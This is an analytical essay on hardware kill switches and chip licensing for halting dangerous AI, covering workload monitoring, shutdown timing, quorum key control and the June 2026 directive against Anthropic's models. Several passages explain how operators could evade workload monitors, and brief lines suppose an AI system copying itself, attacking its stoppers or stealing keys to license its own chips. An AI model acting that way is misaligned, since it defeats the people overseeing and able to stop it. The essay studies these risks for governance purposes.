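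For one server, that cost matters most, and AI chips make it hard to raise. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let air or liquid through without letting tools in. Sealing a whole rack together would be quicker to design, but technicians might need to open it whenever a part failed, and an attacker who defeated one enclosure would gain all the chips inside. The report suggests that regulation could justify adding about 5% to the cost of the hardware. For a $31,000 chip, that adds $1,550 for defences against an attacker who may be willing to spend tens of thousands of dollars.

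Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that tamper-proof chips would take one to five years to develop. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues still listed robust protection against well-resourced attackers as an open problem. Inspectors would never reach someone running a forbidden model at an unknown address, so only tamper-proof chips could stop them.

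## What a shutdown order would stop, and how quickly

Even if every chip that could run an open model had a working, tamper-proof off-switch, a government would still have to decide which chips to stop. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that American lawmakers want AI kill switches but have not made clear what the switches would shut off.

It is harder to determine what a shutdown order would stop for chips than for a hosted service, because an AI chip has no record of which model it is running. A program on the server's ordinary processor copies the model's weights into the chip's memory, then sends instructions to multiply and add tables of numbers. The chip receives much the same instructions whether the model is summarising a hospital's records or breaking into the hospital's network. Both jobs may use the same weights and differ only in the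 user's text, which also reaches the chip as numbers.

### Three kinds of order

An authoriser could refuse licences to every chip, refuse them to one owner or site, or try to block a single model.

Refusing to renew permission for every chip requires the least information. Nobody has to find the model, because every copy stops when its chip's permission expires, but everything else running on those chips stops too.

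An authoriser could refuse licences to one owner or site without affecting anyone else. This suits Petrie's designs, in which each chip is licensed separately. But the authoriser would need records detailed enough to identify the right chips. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, describes this problem in the case of the June export directive on Anthropic's models. The directive barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and had to withdraw the models from everyone. Similarly, an authoriser that knew which data centre to target but not which server would have to stop the whole data centre, including servers used by unrelated customers.

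The best order against a dangerous open-weight release would block that model on every chip and leave other work alone. No existing design can do this. Petrie's firmware licence only turns a chip on or off. Scher and Thiergart describe a more selective version, in which a verifier approves each job in advance and the chip runs only jobs with a valid signature. In 2024 they estimated that this was two to five years away, and noted that the verifier might need substantial access to the developer's algorithms.

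### Why a modified model is hard to recognise

A model no longer matches its cryptographic fingerprint on a list if a single weight changes, and quantisation changes nearly all the stored values. A user can also disguise a model without affecting its answers. Part of a network might compute *W*<sub>2</sub> *f*(*W*<sub>1</sub>*x*), where *x* is a list of input numbers, *W*<sub>1</sub> and *W*<sub>2</sub> are tables of weights, and *f* acts on each number separately. Shuffling the rows of *W*<sub>1</sub> and the columns of *W*<sub>2</sub> in the same way moves the weights but leaves the result unchanged. With 1,000 intermediate numbers, there are more than 10<sup>2,500</sup> possible orders, far too many to list.

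Researchers therefore look for a statistical resemblance instead of an exact match. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared several methods on models that people had fine-tuned (trained further), quantised or pruned (stripped of some weights). On pruned models, one method based on the stored weights found almost no resemblance to the original, and another gave scores below 0.58, where 1 is a perfect match. A method called TrFP, which examines the model's computation, gave scores close to 1 for every fine-tuned model, and its scores stayed high for the pruned ones. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares models' outputs, which still works after quantisation but cannot reliably establish exactly where a model came from.

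These methods help an investigator who already has the suspect model or can send it questions. Building one into a chip would require a trusted component that can read the workload data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists this access among the requirements for its secure processor. Owners would have to trust that component with information that a simple usage meter does not collect.

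A method that still recognizes a model after fine-tuning has trouble telling a dangerous adaptation from a harmless one. A hospital's version of a Qwen model and a criminal's version would both match the original. A government might want to block every version if the original model were dangerous, but if the danger came from one person's fine-tuning, a block would also hit thousands of users who had only started from the same model.

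### What workload checks can measure

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish between counting how much work a chip does, classifying the type of work, and verifying details such as the data or model involved. Researchers have made good progress on classifying work, especially detecting training.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples covering 17 open-weight models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for previously unseen models. It must therefore rely on features that different models share, such as the brief dip in power when a chip updates the weights during training. Those features help detect secret training but reveal little about which model is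 answering questions.

An operator can also disguise the work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that GPUs already report, such as power draw, to detect training. They reached 98% accuracy across nine types of GPU, but detected only 43% of cases when small training updates were hidden among inference. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator could falsify these readings, because the operator controls the software that reports them. An outside sensor avoids that weakness but has to be physically attached to the machine.

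*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a different approach. The operator declares the permitted work, the verifier records its electrical pattern, and software raises an alarm when the pattern changes. On one H200 GPU, this caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is a tiny sample, but at that rate a site with 10,000 GPUs would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

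The recordings also need protection. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, the system missed one form of hidden training entirely, with no sign that anything was wrong. The experiment used only one small model design, so it does not show that the method could detect someone swapping one model for another.

An inspector can check a declared model more directly by repeating some of its work. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the results can match exactly if the model, software and device are the same, but that otherwise the inspector has to allow for small rounding differences. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced results exactly without identical hardware, given enough information about the original run. Such a check could expose a data centre that declared a permitted model and ran a forbidden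 one. But it requires records from the operator, which someone secretly running a banned model at home would not supply.

### An agent in three countries

At each level, from chips to networks, officials can choose between narrow and broad actions. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a framework CSET published in November, proposes that officials ask four questions before ordering a shutdown: where the incident originates, which action would end it with the least disruption, who controls that action, and how to check that it worked.

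Suppose criminals turn an open model into an agent that breaks into company networks. They run it on rented servers in Germany, Singapore and Brazil, and on four private machines. Every chip they use has a three-day licence.

Victims would see the network addresses the attacks came from, but these might belong to relay machines. Hugging Face stopped the July break-in without knowing where it came from, and Perez recounts that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, suggest tracing rogue AI systems through their network addresses, but warn that finding the systems could be effectively impossible.

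If investigators did trace the rented servers, each cloud host could match the address to a customer and suspend the account. The authoriser would need to know which chip the customer was using before it could refuse the licence, and would probably have to ask the same host. A cooperative host could therefore stop the agent sooner without the chip switch. The switch would be most useful when a host refused to cooperate, but it would also do the most collateral damage in that case. If the Brazilian host refused to help, for example, the authoriser could use location records to refuse licences to all its chips, which would also stop its other customers.

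An internet provider could identify the subscribers running the private machines and disconnect them. That would interrupt the break-ins, but a model helping its owner plan a physical attack could keep working offline. A power company could cut off the building, though the owner might have a generator. If sales records or licence applications linked a chip to the owner, the authoriser could refuse the chip a licence, and neither a generator nor a new internet connection would help the owner.

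The table compares these actions, with rough times for a party that has found the target and agreed to act:

| Who acts | Narrowest practical action | Time to take effect | What else stops | How the agent could continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Suspend one account or server | Minutes | The customer's other work | On another host |
| Network operator | Block one address | Minutes | Other traffic from that address | Through a new address, or offline |
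| Power supplier | Disconnect one building | Minutes to hours, or longer with backup power | Everything electrical in the building | On a machine elsewhere |
| Chip authoriser | Refuse one chip | Up to three days | Everything that uses the chip | On another licensed chip |

None of these actions reliably stops the whole agent. The model runs on AI chips, but the program that sends the agent's emails and uses its stolen passwords can run on an ordinary processor. If one chip stops, that program can send its next request to another copy of the model. Perez also points out that a shutdown does not undo what an agent has already done, such as sending messages or changing records. Malicious software the agent has planted would keep running without any AI chip.

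Software controls can be narrower. Axios describes a Salesforce product that can halt a single request, session or agent by blocking the credentials it needs. But it works only where the company controls those credentials, and criminals running their own agent would not give it that control.

Coordinating the hosts would take work. Perez compares the problem to the Conficker worm, which began spreading in 2008. Containing it required antivirus companies, domain registries and internet service providers to cooperate, and nobody could force them to. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found none in force that covered the servers, chips or power supply. A licensing system could avoid the coordination problem by letting one authoriser stop chips in all three countries, if those countries had accepted the system.

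Checking whether the shutdown had worked would be difficult because a chip that stops requesting licences might be off, unplugged or in the hands of someone who has defeated the switch. The agent might also have moved to another machine, as copying a 500-gigabyte model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes only about 67 minutes. Investigators would need to act against all known machines at about the same time, then watch for new attacks.

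### How long a refused chip keeps running

If licences last three days, a chip that renewed just before the order can run for three more days, while a chip about to renew stops almost immediately. If renewals are spread evenly, chips run for an average of a day and a half after the order. An owner who had stored one spare licence could keep a chip running for up to six days. Petrie suggests that regulators could require proof that an owner has used earlier licences before issuing more.

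Finding the agent would add to this delay. If tracing took four days, as it did in July, a refused chip might run for a week after the attack. The operator of a hosted model can act much faster. Axios reports that OpenAI's responders must pause suspicious activity unless they identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes.

Shorter licences would stop a chip sooner but make a failure of the licensing service more harmful. The next table assumes that chips renew only when their licences run out, that renewals are spread evenly, and that nobody has a spare:

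| Licence length | Longest wait after refusal | Average wait | Legitimate chips stopped by a six-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | All |
| 1 day | 1 day | 12 hours | 25% |
| 3 days | 3 days | 36 hours | 8% |
| 7 days | 7 days | 3.5 days | 4% |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | 1% |

Renewing licences early would protect legitimate users from outages, but it would also give a refused chip more time to run. A chip cannot distinguish an outage from a refusal, because in both cases no new licence arrives. If every chip must be able to keep running through a two-day outage, every refused chip can also run for at least two days.

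These times are based on licences that last a fixed number of days. In Petrie's embedded design, a licence allows a fixed number of operations instead, so a lightly used chip stops later. A licence sized for three days at full speed would last 30 days on a chip doing a tenth as much work.

The difference could be much greater for someone running a single copy of a model. Running the 70-billion-weight model at 4 bits for one user takes about 1.3% of an H100's arithmetic capacity, because memory speed limits the chip to about 96 tokens a second. If the licence counted only arithmetic and allowed three days' worth at full speed, the chip could run this job for more than seven months. Counting memory transfers as well would largely fix this, because the job uses the memory almost constantly. Petrie's firmware version is less vulnerable because it counts clock cycles, which continue while the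 chip waits for memory.

Cutting the power could shorten the wait. The embedded design resets every allowance to zero at power-on, so even a brief interruption, if it outlasted any backup batteries, would force the owner to request a new licence, which the authoriser could refuse. In the firmware version, a chip also loses the unused part of its current licence when it powers off, but it could restart with a stored spare licence.

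### What a broad order would break

If an authoriser stopped issuing three-day licences to all the systems Nvidia gives as examples, from medical scanners and air-traffic radar to supercomputers, about a third could stop on the first day. A hospital might have to send a stroke patient to another hospital for a scan, but that hospital's scanner might have stopped too. Airports might have to reduce flights, and research groups could lose unsaved work.

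A rule limited to data-centre chips would spare a scanner or radar system with its own GPU on site, but a rule that covered private machines, as in the incident above, might not. Extending the switch to more of the hardware that can run open models would also extend it to more equipment that people depend on.

The harm from a shutdown could grow as organisations rely more on AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) warns that if an advanced AI system were built into power grids, communications networks and the financial system, shutting it down might disrupt civilisation.

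An authoriser could reduce the harm from a shutdown by continuing to license hospitals and other essential services. If these exemptions covered just 1% of a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, 200,000 would stay on, and a capable agent might try to break into them. Exemptions would still be worth the risk, because the exempt chips would be at known sites, whose operators could disconnect them from the internet or watch them closely.

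Restarting would take planning too. Perez notes that Anthropic took 19 days to restore access to its models in stages after the June directive. Most shutdown rules don't cover restarting. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would at least have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

### When a government might accept the harm

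The strongest argument for a broad order is that the alternatives could do more harm. To stop an AI system that had spread across personal computers, Barnett and colleagues suggest research into shutting down parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses, and using cyber weapons on a large scale. Those measures could also stop water pumps, telephones and hospital refrigerators. Refusing licences to AI chips would leave most ordinary computers running, and the authoriser could reverse the order by issuing new licences.

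Whether a shutdown is worthwhile also depends on the scale of the threat. A worldwide shutdown that caused 10,000 deaths would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of AI killing all 8 billion people by more than one in 800,000, counting only those lives. This is a powerful argument in a real emergency, but it could also justify a shutdown after almost any alarm. Officials would need good evidence that the threat was real and that stopping the chips would reduce it.

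*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers, argues for stopping essentially all AI research and development because nobody knows where the dangerous thresholds lie. This argument supports a planned halt better than a sudden one. With months of notice, hospitals could arrange exemptions or move essential software to other machines, whereas an emergency order might give them only days.

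A broad order would be most useful against an AI system that needed many chips and whose harm grew over days or weeks. It would do little about a weapon design that the system had already sent to someone. If licences lasted three days, a capable system could also have time to copy itself or attack the people trying to stop it. In that case, a government would do better to order cooperative data centres to disconnect their machines immediately, and rely on refusing licences to operators who ignored the order or whom it could not reach.

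## Who would control the switch and how it could be abused

An authoriser can stop a licensed chip by not signing its next licence. Petrie leaves the choice of authoriser outside the scope of the 2025 design, but mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as candidates. Chipmakers are another option, because they already sign the firmware their chips depend on.

To stop a criminal's chips but spare a hospital's, an authoriser needs records of who owns which chips. The same records would let it stop the chips of a newspaper, a business rival or an unfriendly government. Licences could hide the owner's identity from the authoriser, but then the authoriser could only stop all the chips or none of them.

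### Chipmakers, regulators and groups of states

A chipmaker could set up licensing fastest, but many of its largest customers are also its rivals. Amazon, Google and Microsoft buy Nvidia's chips and design their own. If Nvidia issued the licences, it could delay renewals for a customer that was buying fewer chips, or start charging for renewals. Competition law forbids the most blatant forms of this, but a customer's licence would expire within days, years before a lawsuit was settled. A chipmaker has little reason of its own to silence political critics, but it has to obey its government. Putting Nvidia in control would therefore give little protection to foreign customers who trusted the company but not the US government.

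A national regulator sells no chips and, in a democracy, answers to courts and voters. But the politicians who oversee it have more reason than a chipmaker to target critics, such as an AI company that had quarrelled with the president. Foreign customers would be the most exposed, because they can't vote and may not be able to sue. Epoch AI estimates that about 28% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up outside the United States. If a similar share of licensed chips went abroad, an American regulator could threaten to shut down chips at banks, laboratories and ministries in dozens of countries during a trade dispute.

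Under a proposal in a 2024 paper on governing computing power, summarised by Slashdot, the regulator would renew chip licences and the chipmaker would administer them. Splitting the work would make it harder for either to issue a licence improperly, but either could still stop the chips by failing to do its part.

Several states could hold the keys together. A guest on a Lawfare podcast argued that the few democracies in East Asia, Europe and North America that dominate the chip supply chain could jointly set rules for how people use AI chips. The guest called this an extraordinary power, but thought they could use it legitimately and to benefit any country that joined. Countries outside the group would have less reason to be reassured. In March 2022 the European Union cut seven Russian banks off from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. Russia had been building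 its own network since 2014, when Western politicians first threatened to cut it off. A state that expected to lose its chip licences would have a similar reason to make its own chips.

### The H20 dispute

In the summer of 2025, China raised the concern that its chips could be disabled from abroad, although nobody was licensing chips. The US government had blocked sales of the H20, Nvidia's chip for China, in April and allowed them again in mid-July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and hand over documents. Tang (2025) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts, who had supposedly said that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking and remotely disabling its chips. The regulator also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking,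 which Huizenga and Foster had put into the Chip Security Act that May.

The regulator's statement, as China Daily (2025) published it, was about how far the technology had advanced. Neither account describes evidence that any H20 contained it. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone control them remotely. Outsiders can't easily check this denial because they would have to examine Nvidia's firmware and circuits in detail. Nobody has publicly shown that the H20 had a switch, but a suspicious buyer could not rule one out.

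In August, Chinese officials pressed local companies, especially those with government ties, to stop buying Nvidia's chips. Fortune (2025) reports that officials questioned the chips' security after American discussions of back doors and kill switches. Late that month Nvidia reported no H20 sales to China for the previous quarter, but that quarter had ended on 27 July, before the summons, so the next quarter is more informative. Nvidia had expected to sell $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in that quarter if geopolitical problems eased (Paoli, 2025, *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street’s sky-high expectations, but the stock fell*). It sold about $50 million worth, at most 2.5% of what it had expected. TrendForce reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, blamed geopolitical tensions and growing competition.

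Beijing also had a commercial motive. When Washington allowed sales of the more powerful H200, Nvidia again reported no revenue from China in early 2026. The Daily Upside attributes this to Beijing's wish to promote domestic chips such as Huawei's, and notes that China also moved to block one of Nvidia's gaming cards. Chinese customers did buy later that year. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, puts sales of licensed chips from the H200's generation at $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The Chip Security Act was much closer to becoming law by then than in 2025, which suggests that fear of American controls was not Beijing's main reason for refusing the chips earlier.

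Nvidia has since stopped these shipments, although the US government still permits them (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Kress did not explain why Nvidia stopped. The security fear was probably a convenient argument for a policy that Beijing favoured anyway. Even so, talk of a switch gave a rival government that argument, and a real switch would strengthen it.

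### The June 2026 directive

The clearest recent case of a government shutting down AI happened in the United States. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern.

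The government has not published its legal basis, but *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the likely one. Export rules allow the Commerce Department to send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. Officials had previously used such letters to block chip sales to China. It is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

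The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had revealed only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. They were already in conflict. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. That conflict doesn't prove that the June order was political, but the letter contained no evidence that would let outsiders judge whether it was.

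In late June the government allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. It also agreed to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Earlier in June, an executive order had made such testing voluntary and ruled out compulsory licensing. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had strong reasons to settle quickly. The power to shut down its products therefore gave the government leverage to obtain something no law required.

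Supporters of formal shutdown powers say the episode proves that such powers are needed. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) argues that Washington had to improvise with a trade law that sets no thresholds for danger and offers no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. Opponents say the episode shows how governments would use such powers. R Street, a free-market think tank, notes that the same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government did not restrict. It warns that any future administration could use the same tool against a company it found inconvenient. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the government later restricted GPT-5.6 too. That weakens the charge of favouritism but doesn't explain why the government didn't restrict GPT-5.5.

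Both readings are reasonable, and Anthropic holds a version of each. Two days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for compulsory outside testing of AI models, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted the government to be able to block models that failed, with protections against political favouritism.

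Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not see the order as a deliberate kill switch against them. That is probably right about Washington's motives, but customers lose access whatever the motive. The CEPA think tank reports that the ban angered Europeans and hurt people defending networks against cyberattacks.

Some customers could switch to another model. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as a model that anyone could download and run regardless of borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this a response to the directive, but training such a model takes much longer than a day, so the order can have affected only the timing and advertising of the release. If a government stopped a customer's chips instead, switching to an open-weight model would not help, because the customer would need working chips to run it.

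### What the Clipper chip got wrong

The best-known precedent for government-held keys in ordinary products is the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. The chip would encrypt telephone calls, and the government would keep a copy of each chip's key so that police with legal authority could listen. Officials planned to split each copy between the Treasury Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology so that neither agency could decrypt calls alone. Both agencies are part of the executive branch, so one president would have had authority over both halves.

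The US government had given up on the Clipper chip by 1996. Nvidia says Clipper failed because researchers found flaws in it, the central store of keys was an attractive target, and the back door destroyed users' confidence. Matt Blaze's discovery that users could lock the government out supports the first point. Nvidia leaves out two commercial reasons that probably mattered at least as much. Private buyers did not have to use Clipper and could get free encryption software without a government key, and foreign buyers had no reason to want a telephone whose keys were held by the US government.

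An official who misused Clipper keys could have listened to someone's calls for years without the victim noticing. Chip licences carry less of this risk, because a meter need not reveal what the chip is doing and the owner notices a refused licence within days. The authoriser can also reverse a refusal, whereas the loss of privacy from eavesdropping can't be undone.

The other main difference is that people could avoid Clipper by copying a free program, but they can't copy an AI chip. A compulsory licence on all leading chips would be harder to escape, so it would work better than Clipper but also be more dangerous, because whoever controlled it would have more power. Gaming cards and Chinese chips are the closest equivalents to the free software of the 1990s, but they are useful mainly to people with modest needs or Chinese suppliers.

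### How many refusals stop the chips

Petrie proposes protecting the signing keys with a quorum, so that several independent parties must cooperate to use them. Under a three-of-five rule, five organisations each hold a share of the key, and any three together can issue a licence.

A standard way to create the shares is to draw a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the secret key. Each organisation gets one point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, so any three organisations could work out the key, but two points fit a different parabola for every possible key and so reveal nothing about it. Newer methods let three holders produce a signature without putting the whole key together. The result is an ordinary signature, so the chip can check it without any circuitry for handling a quorum.

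If chips ran until they received an "off" command, a three-of-five rule would prevent any one or two holders from stopping them. With a deadman's switch, three holders must instead agree to keep the chips running. The rule therefore prevents one or two holders from issuing improper licences, but any three can force a shutdown by refusing to agree.

Suppose there are *n* holders and a licence needs *k* signatures. If *b* of them refuse, *n* − *b* are left, and the chips stop once that number is below *k*. The smallest group that can stop them therefore has *n* − *k* + 1 members:

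| Rule | Holders needed to issue a licence | Refusals that stop the chips | Refusals as a share of holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 67% |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 80% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 60% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 40% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 | 43% |
| 7 of 9 | 7 | 3 | 33% |
| 10 of 15 | 10 | 6 | 40% |

The two middle columns always add up to one more than the number of holders, so with five holders, making it harder to issue a licence improperly always makes it easier to stop every chip. People who mainly fear a secret AI project might require four of the five to approve a licence, which would let any two holders stop every chip. Requiring only two approvals might suit those more worried about political shutdowns, but then two dishonest holders could license anything. Adding holders can make both kinds of abuse harder, but it slows decisions and leaves more organisations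 to protect.

Holders can also refuse selectively, because each chip needs its own licence. Under a three-of-five rule, three countries could license their own chips and cut off the other two, which could not retaliate because the three would not need their signatures. Under a four-of-five rule, any two countries could cut off a third, but the third would need only one ally to cut them off in return. The threat of retaliation might deter abuse, or it might turn one quarrel into a worldwide shutdown. Rivals signing a treaty such as MIRI's would have to choose which risk to accept.

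A holder might also fail to sign without meaning to refuse. A government agency, for example, might be unable to sign during a shutdown like the one in the autumn of 2025, when a budget dispute closed much of the US government for 43 days. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, already signs by quorum. It keeps a master key at two American sites, and at least three of the seven trusted volunteers assigned to a site must attend each signing ceremony there. In February 2020 a safe that would not open delayed a ceremony by four days. Internet users did not notice, because each ceremony normally produces about three months of signatures in advance. If AI chips had relied on those signatures to renew three-day licences, and their owners had no spare licences, the delay would have stopped every chip.

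A quorum also gives little protection unless its members are independent. Five agencies that take orders from one president are in practice a single holder. Clipper's split keys had this weakness. Five governments would be more independent, but governments change, and a chip may run for a decade. The holders can give new shares to a replacement without changing the key built into the chips, but the old shares still work together, so three former holders who had secretly kept theirs could go on signing.

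### Stolen and destroyed keys

The authoriser would have no record of licences signed with a stolen key, so it might not notice the theft for a long time.

Such thefts have happened. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials and read the email of more than 500 people. One was the US commerce secretary, whose department would be a likely authoriser in an American scheme. Microsoft replaced the key. The same year, criminals published keys they had taken from the computer maker MSI. Some were for Boot Guard, an Intel feature that checks a computer's firmware against a key permanently set in hardware. Owners of the affected machines therefore could not switch to a new key. A chip with wired-in licence keys would have the same problem.

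A quorum makes theft much harder. Suppose each of five holders has a 5% chance of having its share of the key stolen in a given year, and that these risks are independent. The chance that thieves get enough shares to sign is 0.12% if signing requires three shares and 0.003% if it requires four, compared with 5% if one organisation held the whole key.

But requiring more holders to sign raises the risk of losing the key by accident. If each holder also had a 5% chance of permanently losing its share, for example in a fire, the chance that nobody could ever sign again would be 0.12% under the three-of-five rule but 2.3% under the four-of-five rule. Every chip that depended on the key would then stop permanently. Replacing a million chips at $31,000 each would cost $31 billion, and the owners would have to wait for factories to make them.

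An enemy might cause such a loss deliberately. To disable every chip under a three-of-five rule, it would need to destroy three holders' shares and their backups. Petrie recommends keeping backups and storing keys in hardware security modules, devices that can sign with a key but are designed never to reveal it. Backups also make theft more likely, because thieves have more places to look. If each copy of a key had a 1% chance of theft and a 1% chance of destruction, keeping three copies would reduce the chance of all being destroyed to one in a million but raise the chance of a theft to about 3%.

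Petrie's separate keys for each batch of chips would limit the damage from a lost key as well as a stolen one. If a million chips used ten keys, losing one would stop 100,000 chips, which would cost $3.1 billion to replace. This helps only if the authoriser stores the keys separately, since a thief who got into a single vault could take all ten.

Batches could also have different key holders. For example, chips sold to Brazil could accept a licence from either the Brazilian or the American government, so they would stop only if both governments withheld licences. This would largely address the fears of countries that rely on open-weight models. But the American government could not stop a chip smuggled out of Brazil unless Brazil agreed, and smuggling was the original reason for licensing.

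### Logs, legal triggers and courts

A public log could expose forged licences and unfair refusals. The authoriser would publish an entry for every licence it issued, and each chip would count the licences it had used. If an inspector found that a chip had used 120 licences but the log listed only 100 for it, the other 20 would be forgeries. Petrie suggests that the security blocks could produce a hard-to-alter record of the chip's activity.

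Refusals are harder to log than licences because a refusal produces nothing to record. The log would also have to include requests, and the authoriser would have to give the owner a signed receipt for each one. An owner with a receipt but no licence could then prove that the authoriser had refused or failed to answer. A full public log would show rivals how many chips a company or an army was running, so the authoriser might publish only coded entries that owners and inspectors could check.

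Laws could also limit when an authoriser may refuse. The U.S. House bill on AI kill switches is a useful model, although it does not deal with chips. Incidents that would justify an order include unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage, interference with a shutdown, and an AI system pursuing goals that its developer and operator did not intend. The response must be proportionate, and the government must explain its decision in a report to Congress.

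The June shutdown would probably not have met these triggers, because they don't include a demonstration that someone can bypass a model's safeguards. But Lieu's bill leaves export law unchanged, so an official who could not meet the new test could still send another "is informed" letter and repeat the episode Lieu criticises. To prevent that, Congress would have to limit the old power as well as create a new one. A chip-licensing law would need the same limit, because otherwise the Commerce Department might use such a letter to order an American authoriser to stop serving foreign customers.

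The bill's other safeguards have gaps too. It sets no deadline for the report to Congress and no expiration date for orders. If a company asks for reconsideration and the government doesn't answer within five days, the request is considered denied. The company can ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, but its customers cannot.

This timetable would be too slow for chips. With three-day licences and no spares, every refused chip would have stopped before the five days were up. A chip law could instead require a judge to approve each refusal in advance, with renewals continuing until then. If the judge took one day, a dangerous chip could keep running for up to four days instead of three. The extra day is worth accepting to prevent officials from acting alone, because a deadman's switch is too slow for a response within minutes anyway.

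Drawing the quorum from several countries makes the key holders more independent of one another, but it also gives any one court less power to correct them. An American judge could order an American key holder to sign a licence but could not compel holders in France or Japan.

### Concentrated power or AI that nobody can stop

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, argued for building a switch before anyone agrees to use it. According to openparliament.ca, he told Canadian parliamentarians that an off-switch would mean having the technical, institutional and legal ability to impose strict limits if the political will appeared, not shutting down all AI development. His argument is strong because, as CNAS said, a government that waited for the danger would get the mechanism too late. Many voters share the underlying fear, and Frazier cites a September poll in which six in ten American adults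 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity.

A July 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*, argues that a kill switch would cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. With licensed chips, the danger would come from anyone who could take the authoriser's keys or disable the authoriser. A hostile state could halt hospitals and power companies along with AI laboratories, and an AI system able to steal the keys could license its own chips.

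A single mistaken shutdown can be reversed, and supporters can argue that human extinction cannot. Anthropic's customers, for example, got their models back after 19 days. But political abuse could be harder to reverse. A government that could stop its opponents' computers before an election might not have to face a fair one afterwards, and this power would grow as newspapers, courts and companies came to depend on AI.

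Whether the switch would do more good than harm also depends on whose hardware it can shut down. Companies, hospitals and foreign ministries would mostly buy licensed chips and obey the rules, so an abusive authoriser could hurt them from the start. Someone running a dangerous open-weight model could avoid the switch by staying on older or exempt hardware. Extending licences to that hardware would give the authoriser power over private individuals too.

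A shared switch is easier to justify against a threat that needs many data-centre chips, such as a secret project to train a dangerous model. Such a project could do enormous harm, and the switch would be harder to abuse if key holders in several countries shared control and a judge had to approve each refusal than if one president or company held the keys. A government that used the switch against a few people running a model they had already downloaded would accept much the same risk of abuse for far less protection.
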